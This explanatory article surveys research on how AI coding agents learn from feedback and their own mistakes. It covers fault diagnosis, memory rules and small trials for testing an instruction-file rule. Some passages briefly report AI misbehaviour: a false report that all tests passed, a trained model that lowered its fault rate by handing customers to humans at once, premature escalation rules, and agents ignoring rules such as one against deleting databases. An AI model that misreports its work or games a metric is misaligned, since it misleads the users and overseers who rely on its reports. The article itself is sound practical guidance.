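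Accurate feedback doesn't always work either. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini, which had the correct answer and often the full solution, explained what was wrong without giving the answer away. The models had up to ten more attempts.

The models improved a lot with feedback, then levelled off. On competition maths, even the best ended 15 to 25 percentage points below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Depending on the test, another model attributed 63% to 100% of the problems that the two Claude versions never solved to the solver not using clear and accurate feedback. Those percentages exclude the problems that feedback helped to solve.

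Newer results are more encouraging. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised unsatisfactory replies with or without seeing the user's comment. On naturally occurring examples, seeing the comment raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. The test measured whether the revision fixed the user's issue, so a model that saw the comment knew what to fix, as does an agent whose user has just explained what went wrong.

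### Explaining the failure and then repeating it

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new trick questions for a test, without copying published ones. The models included GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, all now old. Each question had to contain the same kind of trap as a well-known one in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

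Only 23% of the first questions were valid. Each model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote advice for itself and tried again, which raised the share to 44%. When a second attempt failed, it had the same type of fault as the first 85.4% of the time. A few types of fault were very common, so random draws from the same mix would have matched 74.7% of the time. The remaining 11 points suggest that the models often failed to apply their own diagnosis.

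Some of the improvement came from trying again. Retrying without advice did about as well as retrying with two of the three kinds of written advice. Similarly, unguided reruns matched guided ones on the failed web tasks. A full explanation did somewhat better on average, but the advantage was not significant in six of the eight models.

Very small models can have a further problem. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured how a failed tool call in the conversation affects the chance that the model writes the same call again:

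corrective gain = log(probability of the call before the attempt) − log(probability of the same call after the failure)

A helpful error message should make this measure positive, but it was negative for all six models, which had 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When Gumaan compared four possible calls, the average probability of the one that had failed rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Most of the effect came from having the text of the call in the context, with or without a message that it had failed.

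Gumaan then let one of these models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, attempt 24 tasks under different arrangements. These are some of the results:

| What the software did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed actions that repeated an earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and error message | 42% | 31% |
| Kept them and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% |
| Replaced the call with a description of the failure | 33% | 16% |
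| Deleted the attempt | 33% | 80% |
| Blocked the model from writing the same call | 42% | 8% |

The drop in repetition after the instruction could be due to chance, although that version solved more tasks for reasons Gumaan couldn't identify. Deleting the attempt put the model back in the exact situation that had produced the failure. Because the software always chose the most likely next word, the model usually made the same call again.

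The effect was weaker in the larger models, and Gumaan declines to predict what happens above 1.7 billion parameters. Still, if an agent of any size keeps returning to a failed edit, a new session that states the correct date order is worth trying. A session with only the original request may repeat the failure.

### Collecting the user's corrections

Saved sessions can show which mistakes recur. In *Using Claude Code to Post-Mortem Its Own Mistakes*, the developer Levy writes that he needed more than ten sessions to build a development environment because Claude had produced everything at once in the first. He opened a new session and had Claude search the stored transcripts for what had gone wrong. In the main session, Claude found 41 messages from him, at least seven interruptions to redirect the work, and five requests to stop and simplify.

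Claude found the same pattern in another project, where it had delivered a large feature all at once and Levy had asked for smaller steps. It then sorted his redirections, rejections and puzzled questions into recurring types of failure. Levy turned these into rules in his global CLAUDE.md, such as to propose a series of increments, build the first, and check with him before continuing.

These corrections are better evidence than a list of admissions would have been. Levy wrote them during the work, so the wording of a later request couldn't have produced them. They also record what he wanted, which he knew better than the model did, and anyone with the transcripts can count them.

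But Levy's corrections cover only what he noticed. A user who believes a false report that all tests passed won't correct it. Some corrections may also reflect a change of mind. Claude did the sorting after Levy had told it to look for the same pattern elsewhere. Levy doesn't report how often a large first attempt had worked well, and he calls the rules untested. His account therefore shows how to find a candidate rule but doesn't show that the rule works.

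### Deciding what needs to change

A recurring mistake doesn't always call for a rule about the agent. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a system that retrains a customer-service model on its own failures at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery business. An outside model first examines a conversation without knowing which version of the agent produced it, and an independent reviewer checks the finding. Only then does CARE decide where the fault lies:

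| Source of the fault | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It makes the same wrong decision again with the same context and working tools | Train it on a corrected decision |
| Instructions | The policy or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | Revise the instructions |
| Tools or surrounding software | For example, a tool expects a different format | Repair the software |
| Inspection | The verdict lacks support, or reviewers disagree | Discard the verdict and recalibrate the inspector |
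| Infrastructure | A timeout, missing file or failed write | Restore the service and draw no conclusion about quality |

Where possible, CARE replays the failure while changing the model, the instructions and the tools one at a time. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown" or lists several causes. When the earliest fault is in a tool, CARE repairs the tool even if the model also made errors later, because those later decisions relied on bad information. Training the model instead could teach it to work around a broken tool.

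A user can sort a mistake list in the same way. If an old test file with a day-first date misled the invoice agent, replacing that file may work better than any instruction. If the outcome check used the wrong date order, the check needs fixing and the agent's edit may have been right.

Over five rounds of training, the share of 559 simulated conversations with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. The share for GPT-5.4, the model Meituan wanted to replace, was 4.60%. Customer satisfaction rose from 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's to about the same level. These results don't show how much the sorting helped, because the researchers report neither its accuracy nor a comparison with training on every failure, and engineers were also changing the surrounding software.

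### Writing a rule for the next task

A wrong diagnosis does more damage once it becomes a rule. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) describes an agent whose stored advice was to give up and escalate after three failed explanations, even when repairs were still available. Stronger models generally stored fewer such errors.

The system in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) stores a lesson only if it comes from an identifiable decision, check or revision, and an observed result links that step to progress or to preventing an error. A failure that nobody can explain therefore produces no rule. The lesson must also remain useful without the names and values of the original task.

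The last condition matters because a lesson that is correct for one task can be wrong for the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a game in which a control reversed direction between levels. In all three runs, Claude Opus 5 carried the old direction into the next level. In two of them, it then rewrote its program so that the direction had to be supplied each time. In the third, it only changed the stored value, which was wrong again one level later.

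"Suppliers write the month first" could fail in the same way when a new supplier arrives. A safer version is:

> Before changing how the program reads dates, check the date order in a recent file from each supplier. This check is needed because edit 2 in the failed invoice session followed an old test file.

This rule describes a procedure, which seems to be the kind of lesson that carries over best. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents gained mainly from guidance on how to work, such as writing their own checks when no official tests were available. Specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5% of the gains. Including the reason lets a later reader check whether the rule still applies. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) similarly recommends keeping failed runs and their evidence with the lessons drawn from them.

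An agent can still ignore the rule. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md and auto memory as context rather than enforced settings. To block an action outright, it recommends a hook, which is a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which compliance was 67.0% when the rules were only in the prompt and 88.3% when software turned the same rules into checks outside the model. For something like deleting a production database, the user should restrict the agent's access as well as write a rule.

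Evidence that instruction files improve results is mixed. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, 2026) found that agents followed the instructions in such files, but the files didn't generally help them complete more tasks and raised costs by over 20% on average. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found no measurable effect on correctness with Claude Code or Codex, apparently because the agents failed through poor implementation, not a lack of knowledge about the project. Neither paper tested the effect of adding just one rule to address a confirmed mistake. That might work better, but the user has to test it.

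### Trying the rule on twenty tasks

Suppose a team collects 20 import tasks of similar difficulty, leaving out the one that inspired the rule. It randomly chooses ten to run with the rule in the instruction file and runs the other ten without it. Everything else stays the same, auto memory is off, and each task starts in a new session. The team then runs the outcome check on each result. These are invented results:

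| Version | Tasks that passed | Tasks that failed |
|---|---|---|
| With the rule | 7 | 3 |
| Without the rule | 5 | 5 |

The success rate was 50% without the rule and 70% with it, but chance could explain the difference. If the team randomly split these 12 passes and 8 failures into two groups of ten, the group labeled "with the rule" would get seven or more passes about one time in three.

As in the smaller test of the date correction, luck alone can separate the two groups. If every task has a 50% chance of passing with or without the rule, these are the chances that the two groups will differ by at least a given number of passes, in either direction:

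| Difference | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 82% |
| 2 or more | 50% |
| 3 or more | 26% |
| 4 or more | 12% |
| 5 or more | 4% |

A difference of one or two is therefore almost no evidence. The team would need about 93 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement from 50% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level. Even Khatri's 288 runs could only rule out effects larger than about 10 to 15 points.

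The team can get more from a small trial by running the same ten tasks with and without the rule, which removes differences in difficulty. It can also count how often the agent makes the mistake that the rule targets. If the agent changes the parser without checking the suppliers' files in six of ten sessions without the rule and in none with it, chance would produce a split this one-sided only about 1% of the time. That is good evidence that the rule changed the agent's behaviour, even if the number of passes barely changed.

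However, a change can reduce mistakes without improving the work. When the CARE researchers tried another training method, the model began passing customers to a human in the first turn. Its rate of confirmed faults was 1.88%, slightly below that of the version they deployed, but it completed only 15.1% of the simulated cases. The team should therefore count passes as well as mistakes, and include a few tasks that don't involve dates in case the rule interferes with them.

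A team testing auto memory instead of a fixed rule also has to vary the task order, because each task can change the notes for the next. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports that stored lessons lowered performance by 4.5% when researchers shuffled the tasks, instead of raising it by the expected 1.5%.

If the trial is inconclusive, it is still reasonable to keep a short rule based on a confirmed mistake, as long as someone is prepared to remove it. The rule may cause a later session to fail, but its presence in the file doesn't prove that it did. *AECG* (2026) attributes a failure to a stored skill only if a specific clause in the skill matches something the agent did and that action contributed to the failure.
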